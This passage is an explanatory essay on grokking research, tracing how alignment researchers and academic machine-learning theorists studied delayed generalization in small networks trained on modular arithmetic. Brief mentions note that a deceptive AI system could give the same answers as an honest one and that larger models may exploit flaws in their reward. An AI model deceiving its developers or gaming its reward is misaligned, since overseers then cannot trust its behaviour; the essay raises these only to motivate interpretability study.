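# Grokking as a case study of exchange between alignment researchers and academic machine learning

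## What grokking is, and which groups studied it

Grokking is a pattern that sometimes appears when researchers train a neural network for a very long time. The network first fits its training examples almost perfectly but fails on unseen ones. Much later, with no new data, its performance on the unseen examples rises to nearly the same level. Researchers at OpenAI first reported the pattern in 2021, in small networks trained on arithmetic tables. The name comes from a verb invented by the science-fiction writer Robert A. Heinlein. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024) explains that the verb means to understand something so thoroughly that the observer becomes part of it.

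Two groups with different aims followed up on the finding. Researchers concerned with the safety of advanced AI wanted to show that a person can look inside a trained network and understand what it does. Machine learning theorists, in universities and companies, wanted to know why networks generalize at all. The groups worked on the same small networks within months of each other and used each other's results, which makes grokking a useful case for studying how they divide the work.

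### Training, validation and a small table

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. What it computes depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. At each step of training, a program runs the network on examples with known answers and computes the loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss.

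Before training, the researcher splits the examples into a training set and a validation set, which many papers call the test set. The network trains only on the training set, and the validation set serves as a check. Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the network answers correctly, and validation accuracy is the same share for the validation examples.

Modular addition is a convenient task for such a test. It means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by some number p. A twelve-hour clock works this way with p = 12, so five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. With p = 5, 3 + 4 gives 7, which leaves a remainder of 2. The table below shows addition modulo 5, with question marks in the five cells that a researcher might hold out for validation.

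| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | ? | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | ? |
| **3** | ? | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | ? |

A network can fit the twenty visible cells in two ways. A memorizing solution stores the twenty answers one by one, so its accuracy on the blanks is about one in five, the same as guessing. A generalizing solution encodes the rule in the network's weights and fills in all twenty-five cells correctly. Both solutions have 100% training accuracy, so telling them apart requires checking accuracy on the blanks.

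An overfitted network does well on its training data and badly on held-out data. Engineers normally stop training once the validation loss starts to rise, because further training seems only to make the network memorize more.

They also have tools to discourage it, which go under the general name of regularization. The one that matters most for grokking is weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight a little at every step. In the version that most grokking experiments use, the update is

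w ← (1 − ηλ)·w − η·u

where w is a weight, η the learning rate (the size of a step), λ the strength of the decay and u the change that the loss calls for. OpenAI's usual settings were η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so each step removed 0.1% of every weight. At that rate a weight that the training data did nothing to sustain would fall to about 37% of its size after 1,000 steps. Large weights survive only if they keep lowering the loss.

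### The OpenAI experiment

Power, Burda and colleagues (2021) presented a short version of *Grokking* at a workshop on mathematical reasoning. Later researchers cite the longer preprint of January 2022, also titled *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), and the figures that follow come from it.

The task was to fill in the blanks of tables like the one above, but much larger. Most of them covered the numbers from 0 to 96, with arithmetic modulo 97. The dozen operations included addition, subtraction, division, several polynomials, and the composition of permutations in the group S5, which consists of the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Each equation entered the network as a string of five symbols: a first element, an operation sign, a second element, an equals sign and the answer.

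The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits and no indication that 12 lies next to 13, so it could learn a number's properties only from the equations in which the number appeared. Tasks that look different to a person can therefore be identical for the network. Multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 97 is the same task as adding modulo 96 with the symbols renamed, and division matches subtraction in the same way. As expected, subtraction and division needed about the same share of the table for training.

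The network was a tiny transformer with two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols. Large language models use the same architecture. Anyone with a single graphics processor could repeat the experiments quickly, and OpenAI released the code.

The best-known run used division modulo 97. That table has 9,312 equations, since division by zero drops out, and the authors put half of them in the training set. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Validation accuracy showed very little movement until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. In between, the picture was worse than flat, because the validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it turned down. By the ordinary signs the network was overfitting badly, and an engineer who followed ordinary practice would have stopped it long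 before anything interesting happened. (The authors ran this example without weight decay, to emphasize how late generalization can begin.)

By all accounts the team found this by accident, though the details differ. Quanta Magazine reports that in a September 2022 talk Alethea Power, the team leader, attributed the discovery to luck, "and by lucky, I mean forgetful": the colleague training the network had gone on vacation without stopping the run. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards left some experiments running for days rather than hours.

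The division run is an extreme example, and the authors presented it as one. They found that long delays were typical when the training set was close to the smallest size from which the network could generalize within the allotted steps. With more data, training and validation accuracy rose closer together in time. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) report in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, an interactive article from Google, that grokking also disappears if the model size, amount of data or weight decay is outside the right range. Small networks therefore show grokking only under some training conditions.

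Near the lower edge of that band, slightly less training data makes the network take much longer to generalize. On the S5 task, with 25–30% of the table in the training set, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. If that 1% means one percentage point of the table, the increases compound, and going from 30% to 25% would make the time about five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and, if anything, tended to grow with the training set. Over this range, the network still reached 100% accuracy with less data, only later, whereas in most of machine learning less data means a worse result.

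The paper also compares training methods, again on S5. Weight decay had the largest effect, more than halving the data the network needed compared with most of the alternatives. Pulling the weights toward their starting values instead of toward zero also helped, though less, so the benefit could not come entirely from a preference for small weights. Some noise in training helped too. The learning rate had to be within a range of about one order of magnitude.

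The network failed to generalize on some tables. For the polynomial x³ + xy² + y, it never generalized within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. It tended to need less data for operations in which the order of the two inputs does not matter, such as addition, than for similar operations in which it does.

A further test included wrong answers in some of the training equations. Up to about 1,000 such errors made little difference to generalization, even though the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set, errors included. So although memorizing and generalizing are two solutions in principle, one network can combine them by learning both a rule and a list of exceptions to it.

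The last result bears most directly on what followed. A network of this kind keeps a long list of numbers for each symbol, and the paper uses a standard method to flatten those lists into a two-dimensional picture. For some networks that had learned modular addition, the symbols formed a recognizable circle, which the paper shows by drawing a line from each number to the number 8 places further on. The networks had not been told that the symbols were numbers, or that the numbers run in a circle. For S5, permutations that belong together mathematically formed clusters. The structure was clearer in networks trained with weight decay. The paper does not explain how the network used the circle to compute an answer.

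Power and colleagues said they wanted to understand generalization. Modern networks have enough parameters to memorize their training data, and classical learning theory gives little reason to expect them to generalize. The small tables let researchers study this puzzle with little compute. Power and colleagues related their results to earlier work on double descent, in which error on new data falls, rises and falls again, and they planned to test existing measures of generalization. In a preliminary check on S5, networks whose loss changed less under small changes to the weights tended to have better validation accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.80 between sharpness and accuracy). The paper does not give AI safety as a reason for the work.

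Publishing at a workshop fits that motive. The workshop was held on 7 May 2021 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main academic conferences in the field. MATH-AI's *Call for Papers* (2021) limited submissions to four pages and specified double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. All accepted papers had a place in a virtual poster session. The schedule on ICLR's page for *The Role of Mathematical Reasoning in General Artificial Intelligence* also lists contributed talks for three papers, and the grokking paper is not among them.

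### Two communities, and where they overlap

Alignment researchers are people who say their work is meant to make advanced AI safe, whoever employs them. Academic machine learning is research aimed at peer-reviewed venues and at a general understanding of how learning works, whether a university or a company pays for it. Readers can check both the stated purpose and where the work is published. Alignment researchers often publish first on open forums, where posts appear without peer review and readers debate them in the comments. Academic researchers write for conferences such as ICLR, where anonymous reviewers decide which papers to accept.

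Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) draw the line differently in *Mechanistic?*, a history of research on the internals of language models. They sort lead authors into two groups by their professional connections and background. The first group came in through the alignment community or the circle around mechanistic interpretability, the practice of working out from a trained network's weights and activations which algorithm it runs. The second has close ties to the academic conferences on language processing. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a clash between the two groups, in which the language researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering old methods. That clash is a poor guide to grokking, because the academics who studied grokking came largely from physics, statistics and learning theory, and many had no stake in the older literature on interpreting language models.

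The alignment side of the story starts with *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, which Nanda and Lieberum posted on the AI Alignment Forum on 15 August 2022. They explain how one small network performs modular addition, and say they will close with thoughts on what the results mean for alignment. In *Interlude*, a note on his website, Nanda mentions that he had left his job at the AI company Anthropic a few months earlier and was trying out independent research.

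The revised work then went through peer review. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines why some abilities appear suddenly during training, a question that any machine learning researcher might ask. The introduction mentions risk early, with the example of larger models that begin to exploit flaws in their reward, but the argument does not depend on it. ICLR accepted the paper, and its program lists it for an oral presentation with the label "top 25% paper". The work was thus released first through an alignment research channel and then through an academic machine learning one.

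The author list is also mixed. Neel Nanda, Tom Lieberum and Jess Smith are listed as independent researchers, and Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt as members of the University of California, Berkeley. Steinhardt also co-wrote two papers about testing language models that appear with the original grokking paper in MATH-AI's *Accepted Papers* for the 2021 workshop.

OpenAI is also hard to classify. It was a company laboratory, but its grokking team sent a paper about generalization to an academic workshop, so both the topic and the venue place the work in academic machine learning. Between March 2020 and April 2021, other researchers at OpenAI published a series of posts called the Circuits thread, in which Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability", according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. Grokking and the method that later explained a case of it therefore came out of the same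 company within about a year. Researchers from the Circuits project moved to Anthropic and continued the work there, and Nanda and colleagues say their investigation would never have happened without Olah's mentorship at Anthropic.

Max Tegmark has ties to both alignment research and academic machine learning. He leads a physics research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. His group was among the first to follow up the OpenAI result. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022), which Tegmark co-authored, recommends the tools of physics for understanding deep learning. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2023), which appeared at ICLR, investigates the size of the weights as a possible cause of the delay. Both papers count as academic machine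 learning because their stated purpose is scientific, whatever Tegmark's reasons for caring about the subject.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, moved from academic machine learning into alignment research. In 2022 he and his colleagues introduced the idea of a progress measure, a quantity that changes smoothly before a sudden jump in performance, and Nanda and colleagues built their paper around it. By March 2024 he was on a one-year secondment to OpenAI's superalignment team, which the company had set up to keep a future superintelligence under control. MIT Technology Review, which reported the move, said that safety concerns are a motive for many deep learning theorists.

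The main weakness of sorting by stated purpose is that it undercounts alignment researchers, because a theorist who worries about AI risk but writes only about generalization counts as an academic. Sorting this way is still better than the alternative, which is to guess at motives.

The groups also read each other's drafts, and the two communities had a good deal of contact from 2022 on. Nanda and colleagues thank Eric Michaud, a co-author of both MIT papers, and Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the Google article, for correspondence or feedback. Pearce and colleagues thank Nanda for help with their draft.

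### Timeline

- May 2021: Power and colleagues, *Grokking* (workshop version)
- January 2022: Power and colleagues, *Grokking* (longer version); Millidge, *Grokking 'Grokking'*
- May 2022: Liu and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Grokking*
- June 2022: Thilak and colleagues, *The Slingshot Mechanism*
- July 2022: Barak and colleagues, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*
- August 2022: Nanda and Lieberum, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*
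- 2023: Nanda and colleagues, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*; Liu and colleagues, *Omnigrok*; Gromov, *Grokking Modular Arithmetic*; Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, *A Toy Model of Universality*
- June 2023: Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas, *The Clock and the Pizza*
- August 2023: Pearce and colleagues, *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*
- September 2023: Varma and colleagues, *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency*
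- 2024: Kumar and colleagues, *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*; Mohamadi and colleagues, *Why Do You Grok?*
- 2025: Notsawo and colleagues, *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*
- February 2026: *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*
- September 2026: *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*
- October 2026: *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*

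## Four views of what the episode shows

Explaining how neural networks learn is slow work that may not help make advanced AI safe. Alignment researchers can do it themselves, leave it to academic machine learning, share it with academics, or skip it, and each option has a matching interpretation of the grokking episode. Most people who defend these options argue about interpretability or deep learning theory in general and do not mention grokking, so the interpretations below are partly inferred from their arguments.

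### Alignment researchers should do this science themselves

On this reading, alignment researchers were able to explain a puzzle from academic machine learning because they brought their own tools and questions.

Nanda has come closest to holding the view. In August 2022, he and Lieberum argued that researchers would struggle to understand neural networks without studying their circuits, the parts that each carry out one identifiable computation. They compared the attempt to doing chemistry without the periodic table.

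He also explained why grokking should interest people who worry about advanced AI. Researchers usually predict what a network will learn by assuming it will reach a low loss. This method fails when two different solutions have about the same loss, as memorizing and generalizing solutions can on the training set. A deceptive AI system would pose the same difficulty, because it would have a reason to give the same answers as an honest one. Its developers would have to look inside the system to tell the difference. Someone who studies generalization for its own sake has no particular reason to start from that problem.

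Nanda got hooked on the puzzle while on holiday. He did not claim to have started from the alignment rationale either, and called it "post-hoc reasoning".

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues more fully that alignment needs this kind of science. Developers mostly try to make a model behave well by choosing what it trains on, such as examples of good answers or human ratings. The data shape the structures that form inside the model, and those structures determine what it does in new situations. Two models can do equally well on the training data and still compute their answers in different ways, so testing alone cannot guarantee safety. Developers therefore need to understand how data lead to structure and how structure leads to behavior.

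Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues support this with a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. Suppose that u is a simple solution that misses part of what the developers wanted, and v is a complex solution that gets everything right. A Bayesian learner, which weighs all possible solutions by how well they explain the data, sees n examples. Its log-odds in favor of u over v are then roughly

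(λᵥ − λᵤ)·log n − (ℓᵤ − ℓᵥ)·n

where ℓ is a solution's average loss per example and λ is a measure of its complexity called the local learning coefficient. The second term is the evidence against u, and it grows in step with the data. The first term is the advantage u has from being simpler, and it grows only with the logarithm of n. The correct solution therefore wins in the end, but the simple one can lead for a long time. If the complexities differ by 10 and the losses by 0.01, to take made-up numbers, u stays ahead until the learner has seen about 9,100 examples. Data that specify the right behavior perfectly can still produce a simpler, wrong behavior if there are too few of them.

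The theorem covers Bayesian learners, but ordinary training is not Bayesian, so the paper connects the two by citing an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on transformers trained for a regression task. The networks first moved toward a simpler, generalizing solution and later settled into a more complex, memorizing one, as the theory would predict. In grokking, networks memorize first and generalize later. A researcher who had seen only one of these cases could easily draw the wrong conclusion about what training favors, which is a fair argument for having a theory.

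Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of steam engines to answer the objection that trial and error has been enough so far. Engineers built the engines by tinkering until higher pressures and temperatures led to fatal accidents. The British and French governments investigated, and safe operation came to depend on thermodynamics.

The analogy supports the need for theory but doesn't settle who should produce it, and the paper takes no position on that. It was written by researchers at universities in Amsterdam, Oxford, London and Melbourne and at Timaeus, a research organization focused on AI safety. The claim that alignment researchers should do the work themselves therefore goes beyond the paper, and it needs the further premise that academics would otherwise neglect the work. That premise has some general support, because machine learning reached its present capabilities with almost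 no theory of this kind, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede, and companies have therefore had little commercial reason to pay for one. Grokking fits the premise poorly, because several groups of theorists had published on it before Nanda and Lieberum did.

### Alignment researchers can rely on academic machine learning

The same timeline also supports the opposite lesson, that alignment researchers might have lost little by reading the academic literature and spending their own time on problems that nobody else would work on. A team studying generalization discovered grokking, and Barak and colleagues introduced the idea of a progress measure. Alignment researchers then contributed one important analysis, and theorists later supplied proofs and corrections.

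This strong version is a reconstruction too. The closest thing to it is a complaint by Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT working on adversaries and interpretability (Filan, 2023). In *Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, Casper (2023) described the safety community's interpretability researchers as a small, closely connected group that paid too little attention to outside work. He had often heard members advise junior colleagues not to spend much effort reading the literature. For comparison, he cited a survey of the field he had co-written, in which one of the 21 subsections was about circuits and only four included a significant amount of work from the safety community.

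Casper's main charge was that the group reinvented or renamed existing ideas. Safety researchers had written a good deal about polysemanticity, where a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, and superposition, where a network stores many features in overlapping patterns. He traced closely related work on "entanglement" back to 2012, the use of "polysemous" and "superposition" for word representations to 2016, and a version of the underlying idea to 1989. Two groups were working on the same problems under different names. He made a similar objection to a new method for predicting when a model would say something dishonest. The method trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a network's internal activations, but its inventors had not engaged with the existing research on probes.

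Saphra and Wiegreffe give another example, activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal activations to see which ones affect the output. In his guide to the field, Nanda credited the technique to a 2022 paper, although two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Many language researchers, in turn, did not know that a second community was growing on forums and chat servers. Some alignment researchers argued against publishing their findings, which they thought could speed up dangerous capabilities.

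These examples are a good reason to read more widely, but a weaker reason to leave the work to academics. Casper recommended engaging with outside research, not leaving the work to academics, and he acknowledged that some of the academic work he recommended had not yet scaled up or proved useful for many practical problems. Readers of his post also disputed how much of this was reinvention. One thought the word "far too strong" for some of the examples, and another argued that restating an old idea in a new way can be valuable in itself.

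The complaint applies only partly to grokking. Nanda and colleagues credited Barak and colleagues, and most of the academics who studied grokking worked outside the neglected literature on interpretability methods. Whether the grokking analysis repeated earlier results depends on what those academics' fields had already published.

Relying on academics also has a limit, because they choose their own questions. An alignment researcher who waits for academics to answer a question depends on them wanting the answer too, as they did with grokking.

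### The gain came from exchange over a cheap shared problem

A third view emphasizes that overlap. Theorists and interpretability researchers could use the same small problem, so neither group had to convince the other that its goals were important. Nobody disputes the right answers in modular addition, and each group could check the other's claims with about an afternoon of computing, which is rarely possible for work on large language models.

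Nanda has said something similar. He later wrote that he had half by accident picked "a problem that people cared about for non-interp reasons", and that interpretability happened to be unusually easy on it.

Other supporters of exchange write about interpretability research as a whole. Saphra and Wiegreffe end their history by asking why two communities with so much in common should not try to connect. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes the clash between them as ultimately productive because it pushed both to reconsider and combine their methods. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that scattered communities have increasingly converged under the name of mechanistic interpretability.

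The author lists of recent papers support the same view. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has authors from the safety organization Apollo Research, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from Harvard and MIT. Nanda and Casper are among them, as are Michaud, Tegmark and Wattenberg, who worked on grokking from the academic side.

Lists like that show that people from both sides now work together, but not that working together produced the results. Saphra and Wiegreffe also attribute the convergence to money and attention. Charities connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Students want to work on it, and many established language researchers began to use the word "mechanistic" to signal that they were part of the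 conversation. When people adopt a label for such reasons, their use of it is poor evidence that they share ideas with others who use it.

The grokking record is better evidence because one can trace a particular concept or correction from one paper to the next. But the amount of exchange depends on how one sorts the researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who sort them by background and connections, list the study of training dynamics as a characteristic interest of the mechanistic community, citing Nanda and colleagues and a 2023 paper by Zhong and colleagues. Tegmark's group at MIT took part in that line of work, and sorting by stated purpose puts the group in academic machine learning. If Saphra and Wiegreffe's sorting is right, some of what looks like exchange between two communities was conversation within one of them.

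### The problem was a distraction

All of this assumes that the explanation was worth having. Some critics inside the safety community, also including Casper, doubt that work of this kind is worthwhile. The reasons he gives in the same post apply directly to modular addition.

To work out what a network does, researchers have to propose an algorithm and then test whether the network runs it. Casper considered the first step much harder. It resembles program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from a description of what they should do, and computer scientists have long known that their methods for this fail on large problems. Toy tasks avoid this difficulty because a person can think up the program unaided. But if a person can easily write a program for a task, nobody needs a neural network for it. Casper concluded that human success on toy tasks is weak evidence about the networks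 that matter for safety, and that researchers should work on generating hypotheses automatically.

One reader objected that toy problems have often led scientists to theories that later helped with real ones. Casper agreed in general, but replied that toy work should eventually lead to competitive engineering, and that about six years of research on circuits had shown no clear trend in that direction. He compared the circuits work to attempting program synthesis by having people write and study simple algorithms by hand, and gave modular addition as one example. In a later comment he wrote more bluntly of "a lot of unproductive work on toy problems".

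Modular addition is a partial counterexample to his argument. Anyone can write a one-line program for it, but that program would have been the wrong guess about how the network that Nanda and Lieberum studied did the task. The network turned numbers into rotations and combined them with trigonometric identities, which they had not predicted. Coming up with the right hypothesis therefore took real work even on a toy task, though it was much easier than it would be for a language model, since a person with some mathematical training can recognize a sine wave on sight. Casper thought that Nanda and colleagues had left little room for doubt about how their network worked, but he objected to their choice of problem.

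Other critics reject mechanistic interpretability, the larger research program that includes the grokking analysis. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie (2023) recalls being unsettled when a listener at his presentation on the subject asked what the point was. He adds that most mechanistic interpretability "isn't even aimed at being useful right now".

Two years later, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that nobody should expect to understand a large AI model neuron by neuron, just as meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following every molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a useful explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Much of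 the model's size is there to handle rare cases that follow no simple rule, and accidents often happen in those cases.

The *AI Frontiers* article also lists disappointments. In one, DeepMind researchers spent months on a 70-billion-parameter model and found a group of neurons involved in a single task, but those neurons performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott do not mention grokking, but they might argue that modular addition has a short and complete explanation because it has one rule and no exceptions, and that finding this explanation tells researchers little about a model that is large because the world is full of exceptions. Hendrycks has a stake in the matter because he has worked on the alternative that the article recommends, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to steer a model.

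Their pessimism is open to challenge. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues had argued a few months earlier that partial understanding is clearly achievable, even if full understanding may not be. Their evidence was that sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's overlapping features, had found meaningful structure inside large language models. This example became less convincing the next month, when Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* (2026) reports that researchers gave up hope of finding a single correct technique, but that the field has begun to feel exciting again. Barez and colleagues still consider it an open question whether current methods can deal with the failures that matter most for safety.

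The distraction took up little effort directly, since the original analysis needed only a few people and very little computing power. It may have taken up more indirectly, because Nanda and Lieberum recommended the problem to newcomers as a good first project, and every newcomer who followed the advice was at least briefly not working on a realistic model. Nanda has since called this type of toy problem largely played out.

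The critics direct their criticism at interpretability research. The claim that grokking also distracted the theorists is a reconstruction, and it is fairly weak because it assumes they would otherwise have worked on safety.

### Five questions that divide the views

People who hold these views could agree on every date in the timeline and still disagree about the questions below, which all have at least partly factual answers.

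1. How much did researchers already know when Nanda began? If academics had published most of the algorithm, or most of the reason for the delay, then relying on them looks sensible and Casper's complaint about reinvention extends to grokking.

2. Did the algorithm hold up? Alignment researchers have a stronger claim to do basic science themselves if later analysts confirmed what they found. If academics had to correct it in ways that its discoverers would probably have missed, the credit shifts toward academia or toward the exchange.

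3. Did the explanation of the delay hold up? A researcher can be right about what a finished network computes and wrong about why it took so long to get there. Theorists cared more about the delay, and they had mathematical tools for studying it that did not depend on reading the algorithm from the weights.

4. Would somebody else have done the work anyway? If another group would have found the algorithm within a year or two, the alignment researchers' main contribution was speed. The answer also affects how much the exchange achieved, since two groups can trade results that each was about to reach alone.

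5. What did alignment gain? An explanation can be original, correct and impossible to get any other way, and still be useless for making AI systems safe. Casper's test was whether toy work eventually gives engineers better tools. Nanda's case for the grokking analysis rested more on showing that a person can reverse-engineer a trained network at all, and someone who accepts that as a gain will judge the same record more kindly.

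## What was known before the network was reverse-engineered

In the seven months between OpenAI's longer grokking paper and Nanda and Lieberum's analysis of August 2022, other researchers published a speculative explanation of the delay, a theory of how a network arranges its symbols, and a proof about a related puzzle.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah had made an even earlier suggestion in a 2021 issue of the *Alignment Newsletter*, which Liu and colleagues cite. He proposed that simple functions that generalize reach a lower loss than complicated functions that memorize. A network can lower its loss after its training accuracy reaches 100% by becoming more confident in its correct answers, so training would still favor the general rule. Shah's idea was informal, as was the first explanation to follow the January preprint.

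### A random walk among solutions

On 11 January 2022, Beren Millidge posted *Grokking Grokking* on his website. He described it as mostly speculative intuitions and said the subject was not his speciality within machine learning.

Millidge pictured the set of all weight settings that fit the training data perfectly. One equation in three unknowns has a plane of solutions, and a network with many more weights than it needs similarly has many perfect settings. In his picture, these settings form scattered islands when the network is only slightly larger than necessary, and the islands merge into one connected surface as the network grows.

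Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, so every step is noisy. The network first reaches a part of the surface close to its starting point, where it almost certainly finds a memorizing solution. The loss then gives it no direction, because every point on the surface fits the data equally well. But the noise keeps moving the weights, and the delay is the time this random walk takes to reach a region that generalizes.

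Some of the hypothesis's predictions are testable. A network with too few spare weights should stay stuck in the region of solutions it first reaches and never generalize. Better methods of random exploration should shorten the delay before generalization. Millidge suggested borrowing these methods from statisticians, who have found faster ways to sample from probability distributions using random walks.

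Weight decay should also help, because it keeps the walk close to zero. Millidge assumed that the generalizing solutions lie there, which fits OpenAI's finding that pulling the weights toward zero worked better than pulling them toward their starting values. He supported the assumption with a counting argument. In a network with W weights, the volume of settings with no weight larger than M grows roughly as M to the power W, so doubling M multiplies it by 2 to the power W. Large weights therefore offer far more ways to fit the data by accident, just as long programs that print a given text far outnumber short ones.

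If the walk has no direction, a researcher who examined the inside of the network halfway through the delay would have no reason to expect a partly formed version of the rule. Millidge did not spell out this implication of the hypothesis.

The post did not explain why networks that have grokked rarely lose the ability to generalize, a large gap that Millidge acknowledged in *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023). A random walk should leave a generalizing region as easily as it enters one. Millidge suggested that networks stay because noise tends to push the weights toward flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and because flat regions take up much more of the surface than steep ones. If flat solutions generalize better, as OpenAI's preliminary check on sharpness suggested, the network would find them and stay there. This makes the hypothesis more plausible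 but less distinctive, since a walk that drifts toward flat regions is no longer a blind search. Kozyrev later returned to the idea in *How to explain grokking* (2024), modeling training as Brownian motion, the jittering of a particle in a fluid.

### Symbols as points in space

In May 2022, Liu and colleagues at MIT described Millidge's and Shah's accounts as speculative and said they knew of no other formal attempt to understand grokking. They wanted to explain how networks generalize on these tables at all, why the time to generalize rises sharply as the training set shrinks toward a critical size, and under what conditions generalization is delayed.

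They mostly studied a model simpler than OpenAI's transformer. It learns ordinary addition of the numbers from 0 to p − 1, without the clock. Each number i has a point Eᵢ in space, which training can move. To add i and j, the model adds the coordinates of their points and passes the sum to a small network called the decoder, which names the answer:

answer = Dec(Eᵢ + Eⱼ)

Suppose that 6 + 8 is in the training set and 5 + 9 is not. The decoder has learned to answer 14 when it receives E₆ + E₈. If E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈, it receives the same input for 5 + 9 and gives the right answer. Four points that satisfy such an equation form a parallelogram, so the model can generalize to the extent that its points form the right parallelograms. In a version with all the points on a line, Liu and colleagues predicted the model's accuracy from the arrangement of the points alone, and the predictions matched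 the measured accuracy well. They did not expect such a close match in more dimensions, because a decoder can then ignore directions in which the points are disordered.

The training data can force the parallelograms to appear. If 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 are both in the training set, the decoder has to output 14 for both. Liu and colleagues assumed an ideal decoder that never gives the same output for two different inputs, so E₆ + E₈ and E₅ + E₉ have to be equal.

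For the numbers from 0 to 3, this can take only a few examples. There are ten possible sums, counting 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 as one. Training on 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 puts the point for 1 midway between those for 0 and 2, and training on 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 puts the point for 2 midway between those for 1 and 3. Together, these four sums force the points to be evenly spaced along a line, and a model that has also seen 1 + 2 can then work out 0 + 3. If the training set contains only three of these four sums, one point can move independently of the others.

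The same reasoning gives a critical amount of data. The numbers from 0 to 9 give 55 possible sums. Liu and colleagues calculated how likely a random training set was to force the points into a line, and the probability rose sharply when the set included about 40% of the sums, or 22. When they trained models, the time needed to form the line also changed abruptly at about 40%.

Liu and colleagues then described the motion of the points with a simplified loss that penalizes every broken parallelogram and leaves out the decoder. Under this loss, the part of the arrangement that settles most slowly determines how long the model needs. The conference version of the paper, published later in 2022, adds a plot of this settling rate against the amount of data. Below the threshold the rate is almost always zero, and above it the points generally settle faster with more data. This accounts for OpenAI's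 observation that networks take much longer to generalize when they have only just enough data. Trained models followed the same trend, but they found only qualitative agreement on the number of steps.

Liu and colleagues varied the learning rates and weight decay to find out when the delay occurs, and sorted the runs into four phases. Each run had 100,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy.

| Phase | 90% on training data | 90% on validation data | Steps between the two |
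|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 or more |
| Memorization | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

In the resulting diagrams, grokking usually lies between comprehension and memorization. Liu and colleagues explained this by how fast the decoder learns relative to the points. A decoder that learns quickly can fit the training sums while the points are still jumbled, after which training does little to line them up. When the points move faster than the decoder, but not too much faster, the model generalizes without a long delay. They therefore saw grokking as an undesirable result of badly chosen training settings.

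Liu and colleagues found some evidence for this in a transformer trained on addition modulo 53. Weight decay on the decoder made it generalize much sooner. Strong dropout, a form of regularization that switches off random parts of the network during training, cut the time to generalize to under 1,000 steps and eliminated the delay. But weight decay had not helped in the toy model, and they could only guess why the two models differed.

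They also tracked the formation of the circle that Power and colleagues had seen in trained networks. Early in training, when the transformer had memorized its examples, a two-dimensional plot of its symbols showed no structure. The circle became clear at about the time the network reached perfect validation accuracy. So by May, researchers knew that the arrangement of the symbols was closely tied to generalization.

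The toy model could not show how a transformer adds, because Liu and colleagues had built the addition into it, whereas a transformer has to learn how to combine two symbols. They also noted that their parallelograms would miss some good arrangements, such as one where the decoder divides the plane into pizza slices and treats every point in a slice alike. Although this was a physics paper about generalization, they ended it by suggesting that such theories could make models more transparent and predictable, which they called crucial to the safety of advanced AI.

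### Hidden progress on sparse parity

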